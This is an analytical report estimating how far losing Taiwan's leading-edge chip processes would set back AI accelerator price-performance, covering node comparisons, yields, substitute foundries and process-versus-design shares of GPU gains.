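# Losing Taiwan's leading-edge chip processes as a setback to computing power per dollar

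## Process nodes, foundries and computing power per dollar

Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced computer chips, including AI accelerators. These processors, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs, do the arithmetic of training and running AI models. A war, a blockade or a large earthquake could put the island's chip factories out of action or out of reach. Factories in South Korea and the United States could still make AI accelerators, and in time probably a lot of them. But their manufacturing processes would fit fewer transistors into the same area, produce chips that draw more power, or produce more defective chips, so a dollar spent on AI hardware would buy less computation. How much less, how many years of past progress that would undo, and whether progress would then continue at its old rate are separate questions. Answering them requires some vocabulary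 from chip manufacturing and one short equation.

### Who makes an AI accelerator

A foundry is a company that manufactures chips designed by others. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) pioneered the business when it opened in 1987. According to *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026), TSMC made 11,878 different products for 522 customers in 2024. (Tung is Taiwan's representative to Singapore and so an interested party, though many of his figures come from market researchers.) Its customers include Nvidia, AMD and Apple, which design chips but own no chip factories, or "fabs". Intel and Samsung make chips of their own design and also manufacture chips for other firms.

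Several companies contribute to making an accelerator. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre on how Taiwan might respond to an invasion, divide the work into design, fabrication, and a last stage of assembly, testing and packaging. Nvidia designs the circuits. The foundry builds them on a silicon wafer in hundreds of precise steps, and each wafer yields many chips. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. For most of the best accelerators, TSMC also joins the processor and memory into one unit, using a packaging technique called CoWoS.

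Taiwan supplies more than wafers. All seven of the advanced packaging plants on Tung's list of TSMC's sites at the end of 2025 are in Taiwan. TSMC also makes logic chips for the base of HBM stacks, and Micron treats the island as a core base for its own HBM production. Chip designs would survive the loss of Taiwan's production because they belong to companies in California and elsewhere, but moving them to another foundry would require redesign work and time. Engineers lay out a chip for one particular foundry's process, and Tung notes that they settle most designs one to three years ahead.

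### What a process node changes

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology, which a foundry sells under a name such as N3 (TSMC) or 18A (Intel). A newer node generally packs more transistors into each square millimetre, and the transistors can also switch faster or do the same work on less electricity. AI accelerators consist largely of repeated arithmetic units, so a denser node lets designers fit more of those units on a chip of the same size. Using less electricity matters because a chip can shed only so much heat and its owner pays to power it for years.

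Process node names once referred to a length on the transistor, but they no longer do. Yadav and Reason describe labels like "5 nm" and "3 nm" as closer to marketing. They cite density estimates from 2020 of about 185 million transistors per square millimetre for the 5 nm process and about 315 million for 3 nm, an increase of 1.7 times. If 5 and 3 were real lengths, a circuit would shrink in both directions and the density would rise by (5/3)², or 2.8 times.

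Node names also don't show how one company's process ranks against another's. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both had "2 nm" devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first was not due until the third. By label alone, TSMC had fallen behind. But Intel's "2 nm" process is 18A, which Intel doesn't call 2 nm. Samsung claimed only a 5% gain in performance and an 8% gain in energy efficiency for its first 2 nm process, according to Tung, while TSMC claims double-digit improvements for its own. Comparing foundries therefore requires looking at density, speed and power directly.

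Computing power per dollar also depends on yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A foundry's costs are mostly per wafer, so defective chips raise the cost of each working one. In a hypothetical example, a wafer costs $18,000 and holds 60 large processors. A 75% yield gives 45 working chips at $400 each, while a 50% yield gives 30 at $600 each. The chips have the same design and speed, but at the lower yield each dollar buys a third less computing power.

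Yield depends on the people running a factory as well as on the process. Taiwan's chip industry began in 1976 with technology licensed from the American company RCA. BGR's *Not South Korea, Not The US* reports that the Taiwanese plant reached a yield of 70%, compared with 50% at RCA's original factory. If that trade-press account is right, the Taiwanese plant got 40% more working chips from each wafer.

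### How much of the world's advanced production is in Taiwan

In a February 2026 study of conflict in the Taiwan Strait, Bloomberg Economics put Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips (those that compute rather than store data) at 62%. The figure is based on production capacity in 2024, and it is the most useful one here because it covers factories located on the island.

Other estimates are much higher. BGR says Taiwan makes more than 90% of high-end chips but gives no method, and an AFP report in Khaleej Times, *Taiwan chip industry sees revenue soaring 40% in 2026 despite headwinds* (2026), says it makes "nearly all" of the most advanced ones. Most of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions of "advanced". The research firm TrendForce uses a broad one that includes 16 nm and everything newer. Tung reports that, on that definition, TSMC had 69% of the three big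 makers' advanced capacity at the end of 2025, Samsung 21% and Intel 10%. More than 90% of TSMC's total capacity is in Taiwan, which puts Taiwan's share at about 62% or a little above, close to Bloomberg's figure. A narrower definition gives a higher share. AI accelerators are now moving from 4 nm to 3 nm processes, and Tung describes 3 nm as a temporary single-supplier market with TSMC as the supplier. So "nearly all" may well be fair for the newest accelerators, and 62% for the broader class.

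TSMC's share of the foundry market hit a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), but that figure includes old nodes as well as new ones, and TSMC's foreign plants as well as its Taiwanese ones. It also depends on what counts as the foundry market. Zeng (2026), writing for the research firm IDC, expects TSMC to have 44% in 2026 under IDC's broader "Foundry 2.0" definition.

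TrendForce, in a forecast that Tung reproduces, expects Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking capacity to fall slowly, from 68% in 2021 to about 56% in 2030, as new factories open in the United States.

### FLOP per dollar and its trend

FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that make up nearly all of an AI model's computation. FLOP per dollar, also called price-performance, is the number of these operations that a dollar of hardware buys. Suppose an accelerator performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and costs $25,000. Each dollar then buys 4 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, or about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations over four years at full speed. Real chips are idle part of the time while data is fetched, but this hardly affects a comparison between two chips if they are idle for the same share of the time.

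Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, define price-performance as how many operations a dollar of investment buys. They distinguish it from algorithmic efficiency, which is how good a model one can train with a given number of operations. The distinction is useful here because losing a chip factory doesn't change the algorithms. They also name two drivers of the long rise in price-performance, denser transistors and chip designs specialised for AI work. Losing Taiwan's processes would directly reduce the transistor density available, but designers could keep improving their designs on whatever process they had.

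Price-performance has grown by roughly constant percentages, so its logarithm follows something close to a straight line:

$$\ln P(t) = a + g\,t$$

P(t) is FLOP per dollar in year t. The intercept a is the logarithm of FLOP per dollar at year 0, and the slope g is the yearly growth rate. For example, Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling about every two years for the GPUs used in machine learning, which corresponds to a slope of 0.35.

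Losing Taiwan's fabs could lower a, g, or both. In the table below, FLOP per dollar is 100 just before the loss. In the "level drop" column, it halves at once and its growth rate stays the same. Here k, the factor by which FLOP per dollar falls, is 2, and a falls by ln 2, or 0.69. In the "slower growth" column, FLOP per dollar doesn't drop when the fabs are lost, but g halves, so doubling takes four years.

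| Years after the loss | No loss | Level drop (k = 2) | Slower growth (g halved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 141 |
| 4 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| 8 | 1,600 | 800 | 400 |

After the level drop, hardware buyers are permanently two years behind where they would have been. With slower growth, the lag starts at zero and grows by half a year every year. After one year, FLOP per dollar is only 16% below the old trend, which would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary unevenness of chip releases. By year 4 buyers are as far behind as after the level drop, and by year 8 they are four years behind.

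A forecaster who sees a sharp fall in computing power per dollar and wrongly assumes that its growth has slowed too will overstate the long-run damage, perhaps enormously. If growth has slowed but the forecaster expects only a one-time drop, they will understate the damage and won't find out for some time.

### Fewer chips or worse chips

Most studies of a Taiwan crisis focus on lost output. Bloomberg Economics, for example, models a world market without 62% of its cutting-edge logic chips and 31% of its less advanced ones, and assumes that chip-using industries shrink in line with the supply. In its blockade scenario, production of smartphones and similar electronics falls by 60%. In its war scenario, where shipping and sanctions add to the damage, the world loses about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of global output.

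That is a sensible way to model one year, which is too short to build a new fab. But it leaves out differences in chip quality. Every remaining chip counts the same as a lost one, and the shortage ends when the number of chips recovers.

Suppose that after several years of expansion, Samsung and Intel ship as many accelerators as TSMC would have, at the same price, with each one half as fast. The chip shortage would be over, but FLOP per dollar would still be down by half, and building more factories of the same kind would not restore it.

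The drop in technology has to be estimated separately, by comparing processes, because Taiwan's share of production doesn't measure how good everyone else's process is. Losing 62% of production therefore doesn't imply that computing power becomes 1/0.38, or 2.6, times as expensive. If Samsung's chips matched TSMC's in every respect, k would still be 1 once new factories had replaced the old ones, even if Taiwan had made 95% of the world's supply. If Taiwan made only 5% of advanced chips but ran the only process good enough for a modern accelerator, k could be large.

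Market prices make the effect of a shortage hard to separate from the level drop k. During a shortage, buyers bid against each other, so FLOP per dollar at market prices would fall even for chips identical to last year's. A measurement taken six months after the loss would mostly reflect scarcity. To exclude scarcity, k compares chips at the prices their makers would charge after supply had caught up.

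At a Goldman Sachs conference in San Francisco on 11 September 2024, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that a company needs enough intellectual property to move its manufacturing from one fab to another. "Maybe the process technology won't be as great," he said, and performance or cost might suffer, but the supply would continue (Goldman Sachs, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissects the AI revolution*). Daum's *Nvidia CEO hints at possibility using Samsung to make GPUs* (2024), which gives the date of the talk, reports that he would consider other manufacturers "if necessary" and names Samsung as the likely one.

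Zeng reports that Samsung has since won orders for AI accelerators, including an Nvidia chip called the Groq 3 LPU. Samsung's process is evidently good enough for one of Nvidia's AI products, but that is little evidence of how much a top GPU would lose by moving to Samsung.

Huang didn't quantify the loss, and he was talking to investors, who like to hear that supply is safe. But at a dinner with Taiwanese technology leaders in May 2026, he said Taiwan's chip industry was a decade ahead of the competition, according to TaiwanPlus' *Nvidia CEO* (2026). The report sets the remark against news of a new approach to chipmaking from the Chinese firm Huawei. A decade can't be right for Taiwan's lead over Samsung and Intel, since both sold "2 nm" chips that same year.

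Yadav and Reason suggest that training a leading AI model on older nodes, such as those of the Chinese foundry SMIC, might cost from under 10 to 20 times as much as on the newest ones. They show no calculation for this estimate, and SMIC is a much weaker substitute than Samsung or Intel.

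## Which manufacturing processes would remain without Taiwan

The setback to AI hardware would depend on the gap between the best process left outside Taiwan and the process that accelerators would otherwise have used. This gap, in years, is the node lag, L. Measuring L from TSMC's newest process would usually overstate it, because most AI accelerators use a process about a generation older than the one used for the newest phone chips.

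### The processes AI accelerators use

Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, list the processes behind the main accelerator families. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs use 4NP, a version of TSMC's 4 nm process. Their successor, Rubin, uses N3P, from TSMC's 3 nm family, though Blackwell will ship in larger volumes during 2026. Google's seventh-generation TPU was in production on N3E, another 3 nm variant, in 2025, and the eighth generation also uses 3 nm. Amazon's Trainium3 uses N3P. AMD's MI400 will use the most advanced process of the group, combining 3 nm parts with compute dies on N2, TSMC's 2 nm process.

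TSMC began shipping N3 chips for revenue in 2023, mostly for phones and PCs, so Nvidia's flagship GPU did not use N3 until about three years later. N2 entered volume production in the last quarter of 2025, and TSMC plans to follow it with A14 in 2028, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*, a report on the company's earnings call of 15 October 2026. By these dates, a full generation takes about two and a half years.

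If Taiwan's leading-edge processes were lost at the end of 2026, the setback would be measured from N3P, the process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. A foundry whose process was a full generation behind that of the newest phone chips could still match Rubin's.

### TSMC's fabs in Arizona and Japan

TSMC's overseas fabs are the most obvious substitute, since a chip designed for a TSMC process needs little redesign to run on the same process elsewhere. The first Arizona fab went online in late 2024 and makes 4 nm chips, as TrendForce notes. Blackwell uses a process of this class. NOWnews reports that TSMC has finished the building for a second Arizona fab and is installing machines there, and that N3 production is due to start in the third quarter of 2027. A second fab in Japan should start making N3 chips in 2028.

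Arizona will get N3 about four years after TSMC's first N3 sales. A possible fab in Texas might take longer. PeopleNews' *台積電德州廠2031年才商轉？* describes an application for tax relief on a fab that would open in 2031 with a 2 nm or newer process, about six years after 2 nm production began in Taiwan. TSMC hasn't made a final decision on the Texas fab.

Taiwanese law causes part of this delay, although accounts of the law differ. Taipei Times (2024) described an existing limit that allowed Taiwanese chipmakers to produce abroad only chips at least one generation less advanced than those they made at home. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'* says no regulation explicitly required this for manufacturing processes until lawmakers amended the Industrial Innovation Act in 2025. TechSpot calls the amended version the "N-1" rule, where N is the newest process in Taiwan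 and N-1 the generation before it.

Later reports described a stricter "N-2" rule, which would keep overseas fabs two generations behind. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban* presented it as a proposal. PC Gamer's *Taiwan plans to keep cutting-edge nodes close to home* treated it as part of the existing regulations on "National Core Technologies", while Lee (2026), in the Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung flooded with foundry inquiries in U.S*, called it a TSMC policy. Its exact legal standing is unclear from these reports.

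The change from N-1 to N-2 may make less difference to Arizona than it first appears. With N2 in production in Taiwan, N-1 permits N3 abroad, while N-2 permits only the 5 nm family, which includes 4 nm. But TSMC's next process, A16, is due in volume production in 2027. It is only 7% to 10% denser than N2P, an improved N2, so it could count as either a new generation or a variant of N2. If it counts as new, N3 will be two generations old at about the time Arizona starts making it, so the published schedule can satisfy either rule.

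TSMC's fabs outside Taiwan would be one or two generations behind its newest process. Accelerators currently use a process about one generation behind the newest, so these fabs would range from level with that process to two and a half years behind it. They should move to newer processes over time. In September 2026 TSMC's finance chief said that about 30% of its capacity at 2 nm and beyond would be outside Taiwan over the next five years, mainly in Arizona, according to UDN's *台積：長期毛利率56%有信心*. By then TSMC should have newer processes in Taiwan.

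### Could Arizona run without Taiwan?

The rule determines what the Arizona fabs have installed on the day of the loss. Whether they could keep using it or add to it also depends on people and suppliers.

The 4 nm fab has the best chance of surviving. It has been producing for about two years, so its machines are in place and its staff have worked through many problems with the process. Losing the engineers in Taiwan who support it would probably hurt yield, and the fab might need new suppliers for some materials and parts, but a permanent shutdown seems unlikely.

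The second Arizona fab is less likely to keep N3 available if Taiwan is lost before the fab starts production. Samsung's preparations at its new plant in Taylor, Texas, give some idea of what starting a fab involves. *삼성전자, 美 테일러로 파운드리 승부수…인텔과 맞불* (권, 2026) reports that Samsung began sending specialists in process, equipment and yield to Taylor in June 2026, a month before it started installing machines. TSMC's N3 specialists are mostly in Taiwan, where nearly all its N3 production is. If they could leave, the Arizona fab might open only a little late. Otherwise, the Americans would have the machines but would have to work out much of the process themselves.

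Processes after N3 would be even harder to obtain. Wu Cheng-wen, head of Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council, said in September 2026 that TSMC's research would stay rooted in Taiwan and that this policy would "never change" (SETN, *傳台積電擬赴德州設第2園區*, 2026). The surviving fabs would have a manufacturing process but would lack the organisation that develops its successors.

Packaging is a separate constraint. TSMC told investors in October that it was evaluating advanced packaging in the United States. Chiam and colleagues name some alternatives to TSMC's packaging lines in Taiwan. Amkor has already packaged Nvidia H200s, and Google and Amazon are adopting Intel's EMIB, which also joins several chips into one unit. A packaging shortage could hold up output for a while without changing the process used to make the processor, so L doesn't include it.

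### Samsung

Samsung's most dependable advanced process is 4 nm. The company uses it to make Nvidia's Groq inference chips and the base dies of its own HBM4 memory, according to Republic World's *TSMC's Packed, Nvidia's Knocking, and Samsung Foundry Smells a Comeback*. Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung* notes that Samsung's highest-performing chips still use versions of this process, SF4P and SF4X, although the company has two newer generations.

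The first of these is Samsung's SF3. In 2022 Samsung became the first company to produce gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel on every side and so controls the current better. Low and unpredictable yields limited SF3E, the early version of the process, to niches such as chips for mining cryptocurrency. SF3 was more mature, but Samsung used it mostly for its own products.

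Samsung's first 2 nm process, SF2, went into production around mid-2025. Tom's Hardware says SF2 is arguably a renamed version of SF3P, an improved 3 nm process. Tung reports that Samsung claims small gains for SF2, which would be consistent with a renaming.

The best public comparison with TSMC comes from phones. Some versions of Samsung's Galaxy S26 use its Exynos 2600 chip, made on its 2 nm process, SF2. Versions sold in the United States use a Qualcomm Snapdragon chip made on TSMC's 3 nm process, N3. UDN's *三星2奈米良率傳逼近60%！喊晶圓代工客戶數2029年前翻四倍 攻AI與HPC* reports that overseas tests found the Exynos used more power than the Snapdragon on the same tasks. Chip design also affects power use, so these tests don't measure the difference between the processes alone. Still, if SF2 were a generation ahead of N3, one would expect the Exynos to use less power. SF2 is probably close to N3, perhaps a little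 less efficient.

Samsung aims to start producing SF2P, the second version of SF2, in 2026. UDN gives its expected gains over SF2 as 12% more performance, 25% less power and an 8% smaller chip. If SF2P delivers most of those gains, it should at least match N3.

Samsung plans to install a third version, SF2P+, at Taylor. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* gives a schedule of trial production by the end of 2026 and mass production in 2027, with a goal of about 50,000 wafers a month. Earlier Korean reports, which Samsung declined to confirm, mentioned 100,000 a month by 2027. Estimates by Chiam and colleagues imply that AI chips of all kinds take at least 50,000 N3 wafers a month from TSMC in 2026. Even at the smaller figure, a full Taylor fab could start a similar number of wafers, though it would get fewer working chips from them.

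Samsung's Taylor plant is already about two years behind its original target of late 2024, according to the Tribune's *Samsungs US chip plant nears trial run in December*.

### Intel and Rapidus

Intel's newest process, 18A, combines gate-all-around transistors with power wires on the back of the chip, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front. According to Tom's Hardware, 18A is 1.3 times as dense as the earlier Intel 3 and delivers 15% more performance per watt. These figures compare 18A only with Intel 3, not with TSMC's processes.

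Intel's own purchases are more informative. The company bought N3 chips from TSMC for two generations of PC processors, Lunar Lake and Arrow Lake, then moved Panther Lake to its own 18A process. Intel had a financial reason to switch, because it would keep the margin it had been paying TSMC. But its processors compete with rivals made by TSMC, so using a much worse process would have been expensive. TweakTown's *AMD, Google, Tesla, and Groq turn to Samsung Foundry* also cites reports that Apple, whose recent Mac chips use N3, might use an improved version of Intel's process, 18A-P, for a future Mac chip in 2027. If true, these reports are further evidence that Intel's process is roughly N3-class or better, at least for processors of that size.

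Intel's weakness as a substitute is that it has little experience making other companies' chips. 권 reports that most of its foundry revenue still comes from inside Intel. Tom's Hardware described 18A volumes as not significant and said Intel was still working on yields. The older Intel 3 would remain available if 18A worked poorly for large chips, but its density and efficiency are lower still.

Rapidus, a Japanese company trying to enter the business at 2 nm, has not yet shown that it can make leading-edge chips commercially. It might matter eventually, but there isn't a good case for basing L on it now.

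### First to market, behind on yield

According to TechInsights' dates, Intel and Samsung both brought a 2 nm device to market before TSMC. Samsung's yield appears to be well below TSMC's, though. The Korea Herald's April 2026 article *Samsung leans on gate-all-around lead, integrated chip stack to counter rising pressure* gives 2 nm yields of 50% to 60% for Samsung and 80% to 90% for TSMC.

Node names don't rank processes, and "production" can mean very different amounts of output. Intel started 18A in November 2025 on development lines in Oregon. A month later, TSMC started N2 at two high-volume fabs at once. Intel's and Samsung's first chips at these nodes were their own products, Panther Lake and the Exynos 2600. A company can accept a poor yield on its own chip that Apple or Nvidia would not accept from a supplier, and Samsung's memory business has been profitable enough to cover the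 foundry's losses.

The yield figures are also somewhat suspect. None is an official disclosure, and TSMC's vary more than Samsung's. PhoneArena's *Reality check* puts TSMC's 2 nm yield at only 60% to 70% and Samsung's average at about 55%. 박, in *빅테크들 2나노 중심으로 많이 찾아와”…삼성 파운드리, ASIC 열풍·공급병목에 러브콜 이어진다*, gives TSMC the same range but puts Samsung in the sixties, and concludes that Samsung has almost caught up. Later reports on Samsung range from 55% in August to nearly 60% in September. TSMC might therefore get anywhere from barely more working chips per wafer than Samsung to about one and a half times as many.

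Some of the disagreement could come from comparing chips of different sizes or counting working chips at different stages. PhoneArena reports that Samsung's 55% yield falls to about 40% after losses in sorting and packaging.

A yield that is tolerable for phone chips can be too low for large AI accelerators, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. Suppose a phone chip covers one square centimetre, an accelerator die covers eight, and defects are scattered at random. If 55% of the phone chips work, the chance that an accelerator die has no defects is 0.55⁸, or less than 1%. If 85% work, it is 27%. Real accelerators do far better than this because defects cluster and designers include spare units, so a chip with a few faults can still be sold. But Samsung's newest process may still be a poor choice for a chip the size of Rubin, even if its transistors are N3-class.

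Most of the density and efficiency gains in the table below are relative to the same company's earlier process, so they can't be used to rank companies. A dash means no usable figure.

| Process | Density | Performance per watt | Reported yield | Production and capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N2, Taiwan (for comparison) | — | — | PhoneArena: 60–70%; The Korea Herald: 80–90% | NOWnews: in volume since late 2025, capacity to more than double in 2027 |
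| TSMC 4 nm, Arizona | — | — | — | TrendForce: since late 2024 |
| TSMC N3, Arizona | Yadav and Reason: 3 nm is 1.7 times as dense as 5 nm | — | — | NOWnews: from the third quarter of 2027 |
| Samsung 4 nm | — | — | Republic World: stable, no percentage | Republic World: makes Groq chips and HBM4 base dies |
| Samsung SF3 | — | — | Tom's Hardware: low for the first version, SF3E | Tom's Hardware: few products, mostly Samsung's own |
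| Samsung SF2 | — | Tung: 8% gain in energy efficiency | Tom's Hardware: near 55%; UDN: close to 60% | Tom's Hardware: since mid-2025 |
| Samsung SF2P and SF2P+ | UDN: SF2P chips 8% smaller than on SF2 | UDN: SF2P draws 25% less power than SF2 | — | Tom's Hardware: SF2P+ at Taylor in 2027, goal of 50,000 wafers a month |
| Intel 18A | Tom's Hardware: 1.3 times Intel 3 | Tom's Hardware: 15% better than Intel 3 | The Korea Herald: on Intel's internal targets, no percentage | Tom's Hardware: since November 2025, small volumes |
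| Rapidus 2 nm | — | — | — | Tom's Hardware: unproven |

### What customers are ordering

Large customers have begun to take Samsung more seriously, mainly because TSMC can't make enough chips. The Korea Herald's *AI demand chokes TSMC, gives Samsung opening* reported in March 2026 that customers had effectively booked TSMC's 2 nm capacity through 2028.

In the latest report, published on 2 December 2026 by the Korean outlet IT Chosun, Lee (2026) writes that Amazon and Google are considering Samsung as a contract manufacturer (*TSMC's 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*). *Samsung может получить контракты на производство 2-нанометровых процессоров Amazon Graviton 6* (2026), a Russian report from a few days earlier, appears to describe the same plans and identifies the chips as Amazon's Graviton 6 and Google's Axion 3. Both are general-purpose server processors rather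 than AI accelerators, and TSMC would probably make the first batches, with full orders reaching Samsung only in 2028. The reports are therefore weak evidence about accelerators.

Samsung will make Tesla's AI6 chip at Taylor, Texas, although a delayed engineering run has reportedly pushed volume production towards late 2027. *Samsung secures Faraday 2nm ASIC order, broadening AI and HPC footprint* (Chen, 2026) reported in October that Samsung had won a 2 nm order for cloud AI and high-performance computing from Faraday, a Taiwanese chip design company. *퀄컴 놓쳤는데 테일러는 찼다…삼성 2나노, AI칩이 채운다* (조) reports that customers have effectively reserved all the 2 nm capacity of the first Taylor fab before it opens, but that Qualcomm chose TSMC's 2 nm process for both of its new flagship phone chips.

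Google is reportedly considering Samsung for key components of its tenth-generation TPUs, perhaps from 2028 (TrendForce, 2026). TweakTown mentions a reported order for three million TPUs from Intel in the same year. The order may be for packaging rather than processors, since Google already plans to use Intel's EMIB packaging. None of this is evidence that a top-end training GPU is yet in volume production on Samsung's 2 nm process or Intel's 18A.

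### How many years behind

If Taiwan's leading-edge processes were lost at the end of 2026, replacement accelerators wouldn't be on sale in 2027, because designers settle most chips one to three years ahead. The useful comparison is therefore around 2028 or 2029, when accelerators would probably have been moving from N3 to N2 or A16 without the loss, a move AMD has already begun.

A low estimate for L is 1 year, which applies if 18A-P, SF2P or SF2P's successor at Taylor turns out somewhat better than N3 and can yield large chips. A slow move to N2 would have a similar effect. Nvidia took about three years to adopt N3, and if it took as long with N2, N3-class processes would still be nearly current in 2028.

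The middle estimate is a setback of 2.5 years, or one process generation. This is the case where accelerators would otherwise have been on N2 and the best practical substitute is about as good as N3. Samsung, Intel or the second Arizona fab could supply that substitute, so the estimate is fairly robust to one of them failing.

A high estimate of the lag is 5 years, or two generations. That would require Samsung and Intel both to fail to get acceptable yields on large chips, and Arizona to be unable to start N3 without help from Taiwan. Accelerators would then go back to the 4 nm class when they would otherwise have been on N2. All three failures could happen together, especially in the first year or two, but a 5-year lag lasting into 2029 looks considerably less likely than a 2.5-year lag.

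## How much of the gain in AI chips comes from the manufacturing process

Putting accelerators on a process 2.5 years behind would set their performance back by less than 2.5 years, because some of the ways Nvidia, Google and other designers have made their chips faster would work just as well on an older process. The damage from losing Taiwan therefore depends on how much of the past gain came from the process rather than design.

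### What a designer keeps on an older process

A chip can do more arithmetic of the same kind if its transistors are denser and faster, or if it uses more silicon, either in one larger die or in several dies joined together.

Other gains come from changing how chips do arithmetic. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying grids of numbers, called matrices. Since 2017 Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have included units called Tensor Cores, which multiply small matrices in one step. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) puts the first version at 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle, whereas an ordinary core does one.

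Number formats have also become narrower. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, but neural networks can do much of their work with numbers that crude. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the operations per second. With a feature called sparsity, recent Nvidia chips can double their peak speed again by skipping zeros, provided at least two of every four numbers are zero.

| Source of performance | Does the designer keep it on an older process? |
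|---|---|
| Denser transistors | No |
| Higher clock speed at the same power | No |
| Larger or multiple dies | Yes, as far as power and yield allow |
| Matrix units | Yes, but fewer fit on a die |
| Narrower number formats | Yes |
| Sparsity | Yes |
| Memory bandwidth | Mostly |

Moving back a process generation wouldn't reduce the maximum die size, which depends on the equipment that prints circuit patterns onto the wafer. Memory bandwidth would mostly be unaffected too, because the speed of the memory chips doesn't depend on the process used for the processor. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM* on building AI chips with 12 nm technology, notes that circuits for connecting a processor to HBM2, an older type of high-bandwidth memory, exist even at 16 nm. The newest memory needs faster connections, but Samsung's and Intel's processes are also far more advanced than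 16 nm.

### Nvidia's own breakdown

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has given the best-known breakdown of these gains in a series of talks. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), he compares the 2012 K20X GPU with the 2024 B200. Peak speed for running neural networks rose from about 4 trillion operations per second to 20,000 trillion, a factor of about 5,000. An earlier version of the talk, Nvidia's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), stopped at the H100, which was about 1,000 times as fast as the K20X.

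| Source of gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 | Share of logarithmic growth to B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower number formats | 16× | 32× | 41% |
| Matrix units and other complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× | 30% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× | 8% |
| Larger or multiple dies | — | 2× | 8% |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× | 100% |

The gains multiply, so the last column compares their logarithms:

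$$\text{process share} = \frac{\ln(\text{process factor})}{\ln(\text{total factor})} = \frac{\ln 3}{\ln 4800} \approx 13\%$$

Dally counts a 4-bit operation as equal to a 32-bit one. That makes sense for someone running a model that works at either precision, but a different measure is most useful here. For its price-performance figures, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, multiplies operations per second by the number of bits, so doubling the speed by halving the bits adds nothing. Without the gains from number formats and sparsity, Dally's total falls from 4,800 to 75, and the process's share rises to about 25%.

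Dally's factors are round numbers, and his slides don't show how he calculated them. Nvidia also has an interest in the result. Nvidia's *Heeding Huang's Law* contrasts the ingenuity of the company's engineers with an earlier generation's reliance on ever smaller, faster chips. According to a summary of his talk in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally again attributed most of the 5,000-fold gain to things other than process technology.

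Del Sozzo and colleagues offer some independent support. They found that speed in the 16-bit format FP16 doubled every 1.43 years across 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. They attribute a significant part of this growth to chip-level changes, mainly hardware support for FP16, Tensor Cores, and larger or multiple dies. They don't estimate how much came from the manufacturing process, and they note that a finer analysis would need design details that manufacturers rarely publish.

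Their data are also consistent with a larger contribution from the process than Dally's breakdown might suggest. Adding FP16 hardware in 2016 and Tensor Cores in 2017 made the best chips roughly ten times faster at FP16. But each year's best chip improved by an average of 68.7% a year, or about 12,000 times over 18 years. On a logarithmic scale, the tenfold jump is only about a quarter of that gain. The rest came from some mixture of denser and faster transistors, bigger chips, higher power and later improvements to the Tensor Cores.

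### Two older studies that credit the transistors

Before the recent growth in AI hardware, researchers tended to find that better transistors explained most of the progress in specialised chips. *The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) uses datasheets for 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to estimate how fast a chip should be, given its process, size, clock speed and power. It then divides each chip's actual gain by the gain expected from these properties, and calls the result the chip specialisation return. A return of 1 means that the chip improved exactly as much as those properties predicted.

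Bitcoin mining chips became 510 times faster per square millimetre between 2012 and 2016. Better transistors multiplied speed by 307 and specialisation by only 1.7, so transistors accounted for about 92% of the logarithmic growth. For GPUs running video games, speed rose by four to six times over six years, with specialisation multiplying it by between 0.95 and 1.44. Physical improvements explain roughly 80% or more of that growth.

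These percentages are probably much too high for AI accelerators. Bitcoin miners started on very old processes and jumped from 110 nm to 28 nm in 15 months, so they gained many years of process improvement almost at once. Drawing game graphics was already a mature problem, with few large design gains left. Fuchs and Wentzlaff found that for neural networks on FPGAs, chips that users can rewire after manufacture, the specialisation return improved by up to six times across two process generations. They expected it to level off as the field matured.

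Except in the Bitcoin comparison, which is per square millimetre, their physical category includes not only the process but also die size and power, which a designer can increase without a new node.

They found that the first GPU designs on a new node tended to have lower specialisation returns than their predecessors, and that later designs on the same node did better. A designer stuck on an old process would therefore still see some improvement, at least for a while.

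Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, published in 2022, took a statistical approach. Epoch used 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that two variables predicted performance well:

$$\log_{10}(\text{FLOP/s}) = 10.07 + 0.92\,\log_{10}(\text{cores}) - 0.40\,\log_{10}(\text{process size})$$

Over the same period, the logarithm of the number of cores rose by 0.111 a year, and the logarithm of the process size in nanometres fell by 0.063 a year. Multiplying these rates by the coefficients gives yearly contributions of 0.102 from extra cores and 0.025 from smaller transistors. Together they produce growth of about 34% a year, 20% of which comes from smaller transistors.

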